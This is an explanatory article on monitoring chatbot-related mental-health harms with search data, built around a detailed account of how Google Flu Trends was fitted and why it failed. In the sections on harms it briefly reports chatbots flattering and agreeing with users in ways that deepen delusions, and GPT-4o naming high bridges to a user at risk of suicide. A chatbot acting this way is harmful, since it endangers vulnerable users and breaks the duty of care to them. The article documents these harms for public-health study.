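# Monitoring the mental-health effects of chatbots with search data: lessons from Google Flu Trends

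## What search monitoring is and what harms it would track

Search monitoring uses what people type into search engines to estimate how common an illness or a kind of distress is in a population. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated doctor visits for flu-like illness from 2008 to 2015 and was badly wrong twice. Researchers have since tried the same method on other infections, anxiety and depression, and suicide. It could also be used to track the delusions, suicidal crises and dependence that clinicians and families have begun to link to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can keep up a fluent conversation for months.

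### Estimating the present

Search data is attractive because Google publishes it within the hour. In Canada, hospital records typically arrive 6 to 12 months late, and death records can take up to two years because coroners' investigations are long, according to *The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations* (Khodabandehloo, Lang and colleagues, 2026). Delay matters more for chatbots than for most hazards because chatbots change quickly, and figures that took two years to arrive would describe a model most people had stopped using. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, cites simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise.

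Nowcasting means estimating the present level of something whose official figures arrive late. The nowcaster works out how the official figures varied with searches over a past period, then uses that relation to estimate the latest weeks, for which only the searches exist. The searches are a proxy signal, an easily observed quantity that stands in for one that is harder to observe. The official figures are the reference data, the trusted measurements used to fit and check the proxy. In the Canadian study, the proxy was the search volume for four English phrases about suicide, and the reference data were weekly counts of self-harm hospitalisations and suicide deaths. The associations were weak, and the study did not go beyond measuring them. Even the reference data could still change, since coroners revise causes of death as they close cases.

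A link between searches and illness can fail either because it was never real or because it was real and then changed. The first problem is overfitting, in which a model matches accidental patterns in past data and so predicts new data badly. The risk grows with the number of search terms tested, because among many thousands a few will have risen and fallen with almost any disease by chance. Loch and Kotov (2025), in their review *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, note that researchers have found a correlation between suicide rates and searches for "allergy". They take this as a reason for more research on particular regions and cultures. The correlation could also be accidental, and the data that produced it cannot show whether it is.

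The second fault is drift, a change over time in the relation between searches and what they are used to measure. If people who used to type their symptoms into Google now describe them to a chatbot, searches will fall even if the illness is just as common, and a model fitted to earlier years will give estimates that are too low.

It is unclear whether searches carry enough information about mental health to justify this effort. Some results are encouraging. Searches about major mental disorders generally peak in winter, and a comparison of 54 areas found that searches for depression followed the seasons at higher latitudes but not in the tropics, roughly as expected if they followed mood. In Oklahoma, the share of searches related to anxiety rose by 1.3% for each additional earthquake of magnitude 4 or more. But Loch and Kotov, who collect these findings, call the evidence on population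 mental health inconclusive. They cite a British study that found Google Trends was not a useful indicator of changing mental health during a public health emergency but suggested it might indicate loneliness.

### What Google Trends measures

Most of this research uses Google Trends, a free website on which anyone can look up how popular a search term has been in a given place and period. It does not give the number of searches. Google first calculates a query share, which is the number of searches for a term divided by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the shares so that the highest value in the requested window is 100. The result is the Google Trends index:

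index = 100 × (query share in this period ÷ highest query share in the window)

Because both steps are divisions, the index can fall while the number of searches rises. The figures below are invented.

| Week | Searches for the term | All searches | Query share | Index if the window is weeks 1–2 | Index if the window is weeks 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.010% | 100 | 50 |
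| 2 | 1,200 | 15 million | 0.008% | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 15 million | 0.020% | – | 100 |

Between weeks 1 and 2, searches for the term grew by a fifth, but searches for everything else grew faster, so the index dropped from 100 to 80. Adding a third week, in which the term made up a larger share of searches, halves the values for the first two weeks, even though the searches in those weeks are the same. Readers therefore need to know the window to interpret an index of 80.

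Outsiders cannot undo the calculation. *Public Interest in Stress-Induced Dermatologic Conditions and Psychodermatologic Disorders*, a study of searches about stress and skin disease, notes that Google Trends provides no absolute counts, demographic detail or exact denominator. This lack of demographic detail already limits research on suicide. In Canada, men are at higher risk of dying by suicide and women are more likely to harm themselves, but Khodabandehloo and colleagues could not separate men's searches from women's. Monitoring chatbot harm would present the same problem with age, since younger people seem more inclined to use chatbots for their mental health.

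### The harms

The harm that has drawn the most attention is the reinforcement of delusions, which are false beliefs held with complete conviction. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis describes conviction on a scale from 1 to 100%, and says most people hold some unusual idea at a low level. In his account, the chatbot strengthens an idea the user already has by agreeing with it. The user's conviction might rise from 20 to 30%, or in the worst case from 99 to 100%, when he considers the psychosis irreversible. The popular name for this is "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Girgis also uses the term for a second pattern, probably more common but less often in the news, in which someone who already has a psychotic disorder talks to a chatbot, becomes convinced that they should stop their medication, and relapses.

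Chatbots agree so readily partly because of how they are designed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism in which a vulnerable person's heavy use combines with two known faults of chatbots, sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) and hallucination (fluently stating falsehoods). Chat logs give this some support. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, the journalist Chris Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes two analyses of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, in which user and chatbot both contributed to the break from reality and the chatbot kept it going. Because the analyses cover only people whose conversations went wrong, they can show how this happens but not how often.

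These harms also seem to develop slowly. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, found a median duration of chatbot use of 12 months and suggests that risk may build up with sustained use. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, and many of the people were isolated. Grandiose delusions appeared 1.7 times as often as paranoid ones, which would fit chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Slow onset would make it harder to link a rise in searches to its cause. Flu symptoms appear within days of infection, so a rise in flu searches points to something recent. If a delusion takes months to form, a rise in related searches this winter could be due to a model released last spring.

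Suicidal crises are the second harm. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Jared Moore, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and his colleagues tested commercial chatbots on simulated mental-health scenarios. Mills Rodrigo reports that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80% of the time. When one prompt mentioned a lost job and asked about high bridges, GPT-4o offered sympathy and then named some. Girgis does not strictly count such crises as psychosis, but he groups them with it because he thinks the same reinforcement is involved in both.

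Emotional dependence is less dramatic and may be more common. In an American Psychological Association (APA) survey published in June 2026, 36% of psychologists said their patients were developing some dependence on a chatbot, and 15% said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not of patients, so a psychologist with one such patient may count as much as one with twenty.

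Chatbots also have benefits. The National Academy of Medicine acknowledges in the introduction to its interview with Girgis that they can be an important source of information for many users, and 54% of the psychologists in the APA survey were comfortable with some of their patients using them. Therapy is expensive and often hard to get. According to a US government study that Mills Rodrigo cites, 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment. For some of these untreated adolescents, a chatbot may be better than no help at all.

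Chatbots could therefore make a population better or worse off overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would otherwise have 2,000 suicidal crises a year, and that chatbots prevent 300 of them and provoke 200 others. A monitor that tracked all crises perfectly would show a fall to 1,900, but it would not reveal the 200 that chatbots provoked. The total is needed to judge whether the country is better or worse off, but detecting those 200 crises requires a measure specific to chatbots.

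### How many people are exposed

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, dated 29 September 2026, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI had reported 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. A survey cited by Mills Rodrigo found that 52% of Americans use chatbots every week, and the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that one in three US teenagers use one daily. Use for mental health is lower but not small. In a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice, and the figure was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21.

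OpenAI's weekly users increased by a third in about seven months, which makes any trend in harm harder to interpret. If the risk per user stayed the same, and new users resembled old ones, the number of people harmed would also have grown by a third. Even an accurate count could therefore rise without chatbots having become more dangerous, or stay flat because safer models had offset the growth in users.

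### What a rise in searches could mean

The index gives one number for all searches for a term, whatever the reason for them, so a rise in searches for "AI psychosis" or "suicide" may mean that more people are reading about the subject, that more people are in distress for any reason, or that more people are in distress because of chatbots.

The default explanation for a search about a mental-health problem is that someone is reading about the topic. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a methods overview from November 2026, explains that Google Trends measures public interest and information-seeking rather than the occurrence of disease. *Culture, Clicks, and Crisis* (2026), which summarizes a study of searches in Google's arts and entertainment category, starts from the fact that a search for "depression" may concern a film, a song or a celebrity's disclosure. Khodabandehloo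 and colleagues suspect that celebrity suicides and the film *Suicide Squad* inflated some of their own figures. Search data on chatbot harm is especially prone to this problem because so much of what the public knows about the harm comes from lawsuits and news stories, and each new one prompts more searches.

Some people who look up a story about suicide are in distress themselves, however. Loch and Kotov describe a study of 43 patients in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour who let researchers see their searches from the previous three months. Some of those searches concerned *13 Reasons Why*, a television series about a girl's suicide that was on at the time. A filter that discarded every query about the series as entertainment would have discarded some from people in danger. News coverage of a suicide can also contribute to further suicides, so the same story may increase both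 curiosity and distress.

Reference data such as hospital admissions help with the first ambiguity, whether searches reflect distress or curiosity. Curiosity alone does not lead to admissions, so if searches and admissions rise together over a long period, the searches probably carry some information about distress. Reference data help much less in identifying the role of chatbots, because ordinary self-harm records don't include what led to the injury. A model could therefore track self-harm very well without showing whether chatbots contributed to it.

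People with a delusion do not usually recognise it as one, so they may have no reason to look up psychosis, though a worried relative might. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects accounts of such cases, after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off family members. However, a study of 20 people in hospital for psychosis found that those in an early phase had apparently looked online for information about their symptoms before they first saw a psychiatrist. Affected people could therefore plausibly produce some of the search signal themselves, most likely while they still have doubts.

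### What exists already

No validated search-based monitor of chatbot harm has been published as of early December 2026. Validation would mean comparing the monitor's estimates with reference data from a period not used to build the model. Existing efforts collect cases instead. The Human Line Project has almost 450 stories, all from people who chose to come forward. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies news reports as AI incidents or hazards. One entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), logs a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. A log built from news reports grows when journalists take an interest, and search data have the same weakness.

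The wider gap is in the reference data. Stuff (2026) noted in April that nobody could yet say reliably how common such harms are, or whether they are becoming more common. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that recognising AI psychosis as a distinct clinical entity could allow health authorities and regulators to start logging cases, much as they log the side effects of medicines. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* also treats surveillance as future work, and calls for studies that follow people over time and relate harms to the release and updating of particular models. Until such a count exists, a search-based monitor can at best be fitted to broader figures, such as all self-harm admissions, in which any effect of chatbots is mixed with the effects of other causes.

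## How Google Flu Trends was built and why it failed

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008, and its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures. A few months later, it missed almost all of the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. Google revised the model, but in January 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu was more than twice the official figure. The two errors probably had different causes. The original model partly tracked winter rather than flu, while the revised one relied on a relationship between searches and illness that had since changed.

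### From 50 million queries to 45

Each week, a network of clinics told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how many of their patients had influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with a cough or sore throat, and the CDC published the percentage for each of nine regions. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team from Google and the CDC looked for searches that rose and fell with these percentages.

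The team began with 50 million of the most common queries, on all subjects, that Americans had typed into Google between 2003 and 2008. It counted queries with different wording separately, even if they meant the same thing, such as "flu indications" and "indications of flu". The team then calculated the weekly query share of each one in each region. It kept queries that had nothing to do with flu, partly because filtering them out might also have removed useful ones. Keeping them also helped the team check its method, since the method was probably at fault if the best-scoring queries had no connection with flu.

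The team then tested how well each query could estimate flu on its own. The CDC figures covered 128 usable weeks per region, from September 2003 to March 2007. For each query and region, the team fitted a model to 96 of those weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and measured the correlation between the estimates and the CDC's figures. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The team did this four times, leaving out a different 32 weeks each time, which gave each query 36 correlations across the nine regions. They transformed the correlations to spread out values close to 1, then averaged them to get the query's score. Ginsberg and colleagues put the total at 450 million models, one for each query in each region.

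To decide how many queries to use, the team added up the query shares of the highest scorers, starting with the best and including more each time, and checked how well the sum estimated weeks left out of the fitting. The estimates were best with 45 queries. The team then fitted one final model to all the training data, 128 weeks in nine regions or 1,152 points:

logit(P) = b0 + b1 × logit(Q) + error

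Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). b0 and b1 are fitted to the data and are the same for every region, and the error term is the part of logit(P) that searches don't explain. Because P and Q are small, P is roughly proportional to Q raised to the power b1. If b1 were 1, doubling the share of flu-related searches would roughly double the estimate, regardless of who was searching or why.

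The model had no other input, such as the CDC's most recent figures or the time of year. The team added up the 45 queries without weighting them. Copeland, Romano and colleagues point out in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's later account of what went wrong, that this made a query's influence depend on its popularity. A common query that followed flu loosely could outweigh a rare one that followed it closely.

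The team had kept back 42 more weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, for a final test. The estimates for those weeks had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.90 for the weeks used in the fitting. The lowest correlation for any region in the test was 0.92. The model also did well in Utah, which it had not been fitted to separately, with a correlation of 0.90 against the state's figures. During the 2007–08 season the team sent its estimates to the CDC every week, consistently one to two weeks ahead of the official reports.

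### Basketball and the Oscars

The list of queries gave some reason for doubt. The team classed none of the 45 queries it chose as unrelated to flu, but it classed 19 of the next 55 that way, including "high school basketball". When the team tried longer lists, the estimates became sharply worse when it added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". High school basketball and the Oscar nominations have nothing to do with illness, but both happen in winter, during flu season.

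In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) count six of the 45 queries as only weakly related to flu, such as queries about antibiotics. They find that a third of the top 100 queries had little or no connection with the disease.

The procedure could not distinguish searches that follow flu from searches that follow winter. The highest-scoring queries were about illness, so the team could fairly say its check had worked. But the team left out basketball queries because a longer list did not improve the fit, and nobody had asked whether the remaining queries would still track flu in July.

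### How many false matches to expect

The calculation below estimates the highest correlation with flu that chance alone would produce among 50 million queries. It assumes that the frequency of each query rises and falls at random, independently of flu and of every other query. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Google.

With n independent weeks of data, the correlation between two unrelated series scatters around zero. On the transformed scale that the team used for its scores, the standard deviation of this scatter is about 1/√(n − 3). The luckiest of 50 million random draws should lie about 5.5 standard deviations above the average. Converting back to an ordinary correlation gives:

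best chance correlation ≈ tanh(5.5 / √(n − 3))

If the 128 weeks were independent, this would be 0.46, far below the real model's 0.90, and chance could not explain the fit.

The 128 weeks were not independent, however, because they covered only four winters, flu levels change little from one week to the next, and flu rises and falls in roughly the same way every winter. If they were equivalent to 15 independent observations, or about four per winter, the best correlation expected by chance would be 0.92. (The formula is rough for so few observations, and the exact distribution gives 0.95.) A query with no connection to flu could therefore match four winters about as well as Google's model did.

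Ginsberg and colleagues argued that a random query is much less likely to fit the flu data from nine regions than from one. How much the nine regions help depends on how independently flu rises and falls in each.

| | 128 independent weeks | 15 independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Nine regions that move independently | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Nine regions that move closely together | 0.42 | 0.90 |

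Averaging over nine independent regions cuts the scatter to a third, so the best chance score drops to 0.48 even with only 15 observations. But the regions were not independent, because flu reaches most of the United States within the same few months, and the basketball season runs at the same time across the country. The last row assumes that both flu and the query have a correlation of 0.9 between any two regions. Nine such regions carry as much information as 1.2 independent ones, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2, so the best chance score hardly falls. Requiring a fit in nine regions would remove a query that peaked with flu in Texas and at some other time in Maine, but not one that peaked everywhere in January.

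The true risk was probably higher than these numbers. Thousands of real queries follow the school year, the weather or a sports calendar, which makes them more likely than random queries to match anything that peaks in winter.

A monitor of chatbot harm would have a similar problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are about 200 weeks of data, and for much of that time chatbot use, news about chatbots and searches about them all grew. A series that mostly rises may contain fewer independent observations than four flu seasons do, and anything else that became more popular over those years would correlate with it.

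### The wave it missed

The swine flu virus, a new strain of influenza A (H1N1), reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In late April health officials found an outbreak in Queens, New York, and flu-like illness jumped across much of the country the same week. Flu Trends estimates stayed below the normal level for the season from May to August.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of the spring wave Flu Trends had missed. They estimated what percentage of medical visits would have been for flu-like illness without an epidemic, then added up each week's excess over that level. The total excess was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Flu Trends' estimates, or 3% of the CDC total. New York City was hit much harder than the country as a whole. At the peak, 14.3%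 of the city's emergency department visits were for flu-like illness, while Flu Trends estimated 1.4% for New York State.

Google and the CDC also studied the failure, in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that the correlation with the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 between late March and early August 2009. Olson and colleagues found a much higher correlation for the spring wave, about 0.95. The two studies used slightly different dates, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of very heavy news coverage, which can matter a great deal with fewer than 20 weeks of data. Both studies found that the estimates were far too low. Correlation doesn't measure whether the levels match, so estimates at one thirtieth of the true level could still correlate well if they rose and fell at the right times.

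The most likely reason for the low estimates is the kind of query the model used. Cook and colleagues sorted the queries by topic and found that 48% of the search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Another 16% concerned related diseases such as strep throat, 12% concerned antibiotics, and only 8% concerned flu symptoms. Searches about complications rise with flu in an ordinary winter. During the pandemic, people made far fewer of these searches than expected from the number of flu patients, which lowered the estimates. The query "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures closely, but symptom searches had very little weight in the model.

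The failure looks like overfitting. During the training period, the CDC published no figures outside the flu season, so the model was fitted only to weeks from the colder part of the year. No pandemic occurred in that period either. Flu, bronchitis, antibiotics and basketball all rose and fell together in those data, so their effects could not be separated. This did not matter until flu arrived in spring.

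The most direct evidence for this comes from Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. They used Google Correlate, a tool that listed the searches most similar to any series a user entered. When they entered five years of the CDC's flu figures, ending in March 2009, 18 of the 100 best matches were related to the season rather than to flu, such as "college basketball standings", "march vacation" and "aloha ski". All 18 disappeared when they added the figures up to May 2010, which included a pandemic outside the usual flu season. Google Correlate matched national figures rather than regional ones, so its list was probably worse than the one behind Flu Trends, but both had the same weakness.

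Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Bronchitis can follow flu, so its link with flu was less accidental than basketball's. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people may use different search terms when they fall ill in summer, and that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would have raised the CDC's figures without any increase in illness, making Flu Trends look less accurate than it was. During the second wave, in autumn, the original model's correlation recovered to 0.92, as one would expect of a model fitted to the colder months, but its estimates were still much too low. Something about this pandemic besides its timing made people search less for the model's terms.

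### The winter it exaggerated

In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old model. Queries about flu symptoms made up 69% of the new model's search volume. It followed the autumn wave closely at the national level and did well the next year.

Flu Trends then began to overestimate flu activity. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were above the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The largest overestimate came in the winter of 2012–13, which the CDC rated as moderately severe but Flu Trends showed as by far the most severe in over a decade.

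These are Olson and colleagues' national figures for both episodes. The total excess is again the sum of weekly percentage points above the expected level.

| | CDC | Flu Trends | Flu Trends ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009: peak share of visits | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Spring 2009: total excess | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Winter 2012–13: peak share of visits | 6.1% | 10.6% | 1.74 |
| Winter 2012–13: total excess | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

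Flu Trends also got the timing wrong. Copeland and colleagues say that Google cared more about getting the start and peak of a season right than about its size. In 2012–13, Flu Trends signalled the start of the epidemic eight weeks early and its peak three weeks late. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, looked at the 29 weeks between 2010 and 2013 when flu was above its normal level, which is when a health department would most want an estimate. Flu Trends came within 10% of the CDC's figure in two of those weeks.

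Drift explains the overestimates of 2012–13 better than overfitting to winter does. The epidemic came in winter, and most of the model's queries were plainly about flu. The model had also worked on new data for nearly two years before it started to go wrong, which a model built on accidental matches would be less likely to do. In 2012–13 its estimates still rose and fell with flu, but people were making far more searches for each visit to a doctor.

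Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, offer a way to make the difference precise. They divide the volume of any search into three parts:

searches = u + δ + ε

Here u is the searches that illness prompts, δ is searches with another systematic cause, such as news coverage or the sports calendar, and ε is random noise. For basketball searches, u is zero, and δ happens to rise and fall with flu. Drift can occur when a given amount of illness prompts more or fewer searches than before, which changes u, or when the other causes become stronger or weaker, which changes δ.

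Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 flu visits used to go with 10,000 searches, 8,000 by people with flu in the household and 2,000 by everyone else. A frightening news story raises the second group's searches to 12,000. Total searches double to 20,000, and a model with b1 equal to 1 doubles its estimate. Suppose instead that there is no news story, but the search engine starts suggesting further searches, and households with flu search twice as often. The total rises to 18,000 and the estimate by 80%. The number of people with flu hasn't changed in either case, and someone who sees only the totals can't tell which happened.

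### News or Google's own changes

People who studied the overshoot disagreed about which kind of drift it was. Google and several researchers quoted at the time blamed the news. *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013), a report in *Nature*, mentions the widespread coverage of a severe season and New York State's declaration of a public health emergency that January. On this account, healthy people who had read about flu searched Google to learn more.

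Google had good reason to think that publicity could affect its estimates. Copeland and colleagues recall that searches for one of the model's queries rose immediately when the *New York Times* printed it in a 2008 article about the launch. Partly for this reason, Google kept the other queries secret. It also used software to detect and remove sudden jumps in a query. Most jumps caused by news last three to seven days, and the software could catch those, but it did not allow for heavy searching that lasted a whole season, which Google believes happened in 2012–13. The pandemic also offers some evidence that publicity mattered, since Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks from their assessment of the model's performance in 2009 because of the news coverage, and called those weeks erratic.

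Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause, because the overshoot began a year earlier. In the first week of 2012, in a mild season without comparable coverage, Flu Trends estimated 2.86% against the CDC's figure of 1.74%, which was about 65% too high. Google had paid little attention to this because it measured errors in percentage points, and the gap was only 1.12 points. Lazer and colleagues also argue that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 brought at least as much coverage, and the 2009 model did relatively well in both. The chart that Google published to show errors rising with news coverage seems to include no news data from before 2010, so it leaves out both of those episodes.

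The argument from earlier scares is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu winter and the first months of the pandemic. The fitting would have favoured queries that tracked flu well in those periods. Only the autumn of 2009 tested the model on new data. The early start of the overshoot is much harder to reconcile with Google's explanation.

Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's own search engine at least partly caused the model's errors. In June 2011, two months before the long run of high estimates began, Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might go on to look up treatments for it. In February 2012, it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which could have led them to search for the difference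 between a cold and flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu did track the model's errors closely. Such suggestions can cause both kinds of drift that Priedhorsky and colleagues describe, because they prompt extra searches from people who are ill and from people who are not.

This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the list of queries, so nobody outside the company could check whether the model used the searches that tracked the errors. A lasting change to the search engine also does not explain why Flu Trends went from 65% too high in January 2012 to 134% too high in the week of 13 January 2013, when it estimated 10.56% against the CDC's 4.52%.

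Copeland and colleagues at Google refitted the same kind of model with data up to 2012, and it estimated 8.21% for that week in January 2013. The newer data removed about two fifths of the error, and that part had probably built up before the season began. The rest was either new that winter or due to a fault in the method that more data could not correct. The simplest reading is that both explanations were partly right. The relation between searches and flu had been shifting since 2011, possibly because of Google's changes, and an exceptional amount of news coverage then made the error much worse.

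News coverage and changes to the search engine could both distort a monitor of chatbot harm. If its builders could not see the changes to the search engine, they would have to infer them from the monitor's errors, as outsiders had to with Flu Trends.

### Why the held-out season gave no warning

Google had tested the original model on weeks of data not used to build it, the standard protection against overfitting. Cook and colleagues say the correlations were about as high for the held-out season as for the others, and that this suggested the model was not overfitted.

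The test on 2007–08 data could detect only one kind of overfitting. A query that matched flu because of a coincidence in 2004 would probably have failed. But basketball and bronchitis also coincided with flu in the winter of 2007–08, so a model made entirely of basketball queries might well have passed, and would then have missed the pandemic. A test can expose an accidental pattern only if the pattern breaks during the test period, and this seasonal pattern held until April 2009.

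It is hard to see how the team could have tested Flu Trends better. The previous flu pandemic was some forty years earlier, long before Google existed, and the CDC had no summer figures to compare with Flu Trends' summer estimates. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure how people would search in a pandemic, and that searches by worried healthy people might push the estimates too high. In the spring of 2009 the estimates were instead too low. The overestimate they had described came four years later, in an ordinary flu season.

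Tests on old data could not have revealed the overshoot, because its causes did not exist yet. In a 2019 study, for example, Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted each of five searches about contagiousness, such as "flu contagious" and "how long are you contagious", to three flu seasons from 2011 to 2014. The fit was good, but in the next two seasons all five severely overestimated the peak. These are sensible queries that most people would have chosen by hand, so picking relevant terms does not prevent drift.

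The way the team divided its data may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Bodnar and Salathé tested methods of tracking flu from Twitter in *Validating models for disease detection using twitter*, and found that small changes in how the data are divided can greatly change how accurate a model appears. If a week left out of the fitting falls between two weeks that were included, testing the model on that week is almost like testing it on data used to fit it, because flu changes little from one week to the next.

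For chatbots, the equivalent of a summer flu pandemic might be a rise in delusions during a month when no lawsuit was in the news. A monitor fitted to a period when harm and news coverage rose together could miss that rise, even if it passed every test on data from that period.

### Three revisions and a closure

Google responded to the missed wave by adding it to the training data. The September 2009 version used CDC figures from the first months of the pandemic. It reproduced the spring wave well at the national level, with a correlation of 0.95, but this was data it had been trained on. It was less accurate locally, and still missed about 70% of the excess illness in New York City. Google then replaced the old estimates on its website with the new model's estimates for the same years, so a visitor would have seen a system that appeared to have caught the pandemic. Lazer and colleagues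 found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years held the original model's instead, which they could establish only from an archived copy of the website.

Google next revised the model in October 2013, more than nine months after the overshoot peaked. Martin and colleagues note that such a long delay makes an early warning system much less useful. Copeland and colleagues describe two changes. Google reduced the influence of certain queries when news coverage of flu was heavy, and it gave each query its own weight using elastic net, a method that shrinks the weights of queries that add little. For the week of 13 January 2013, elastic net alone lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 5.82%, still above the CDC's 4.52%.

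The revised model did better in 2013–14, but its peak was still higher than the CDC's, by 9% according to Martin and colleagues and by about 30% according to Lazer and colleagues. Its estimates were too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks, and Lazer and colleagues could not show that it did significantly better than a simple projection from two-week-old CDC figures. They also warned that the model might estimate too low in a severe epidemic, when illness and news coverage would both be high, because it discounted searches whenever flu was in the news.

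In October 2014 Google changed the method more fundamentally. Earlier versions had used the CDC's figures only for the initial fitting. According to Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, the new version used them throughout the season to correct itself. His account of the earlier years contradicts the 2013 paper he wrote with Copeland and colleagues. He says that Google had retrained the model once a year and that the 2013 version still used the original method. Copeland and colleagues say that Google had not updated the model annually, because the 2009 version was performing well, and they present elastic net as new. The 2013 paper is more likely to be right about the updates, since Olson and colleagues and Martin and colleagues both describe a single model in use from 2009 to 2013.

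The new version ran for one flu season. In August 2015 Google stopped publishing estimates and began sending its search data directly to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC so that infectious disease specialists could build their own models (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

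## Choosing the harm to measure and the data to check it against

Google trained Flu Trends on years of weekly CDC figures, which were based on a definition that any clinic could apply. Someone building a monitor of chatbot harm first has to define the harm and find an organisation that records it.

### What counts as a case

Clinicians do not agree on what to call the best-known harm or how to recognise it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use chatbots, defines "AI-associated psychosis" as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), prefers this term to "AI psychosis", which implies that the chatbot caused the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes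 during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania but do not cause it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, use "AI delusions" instead, because a delusion is a symptom and does not imply a diagnosis.

A count can depend heavily on the definition used. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. An earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the method. The researchers searched patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", set aside records that had nothing to do with AI or psychosis, and had three raters read the rest. That left 73 patients. The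 raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis and that 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm or benefit. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and was the subject of the delusion in 6. The other 4 fell into the study's two remaining categories, one of which was for chatbots that set off new symptoms. At most 4 cases would therefore count if the definition required the chatbot to have started the illness. Under Vanderbilt's definition 28 count, and 56 would count under a definition that included every delusion about AI.

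Researchers could avoid the argument about causes by defining cases the way flu surveillance does. Clinics can report flu-like illness without testing for the flu virus, so their figures include some colds. A similar definition for chatbots might be new or worsening delusions in someone who has discussed them with a chatbot in the past three months. It would include people like Sarma's patient, whose chatbot use was only a sign of illness, but two hospitals could apply it and get comparable numbers.

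Hospitals also have no diagnostic code for AI psychosis. Clinicians record a patient whose delusions grew during months of talking to ChatGPT under an existing diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the chatbot appears in the record only if they mention it in their notes. Researchers therefore have to search the text of the notes, which is slow, and the results depend on the search terms they choose.

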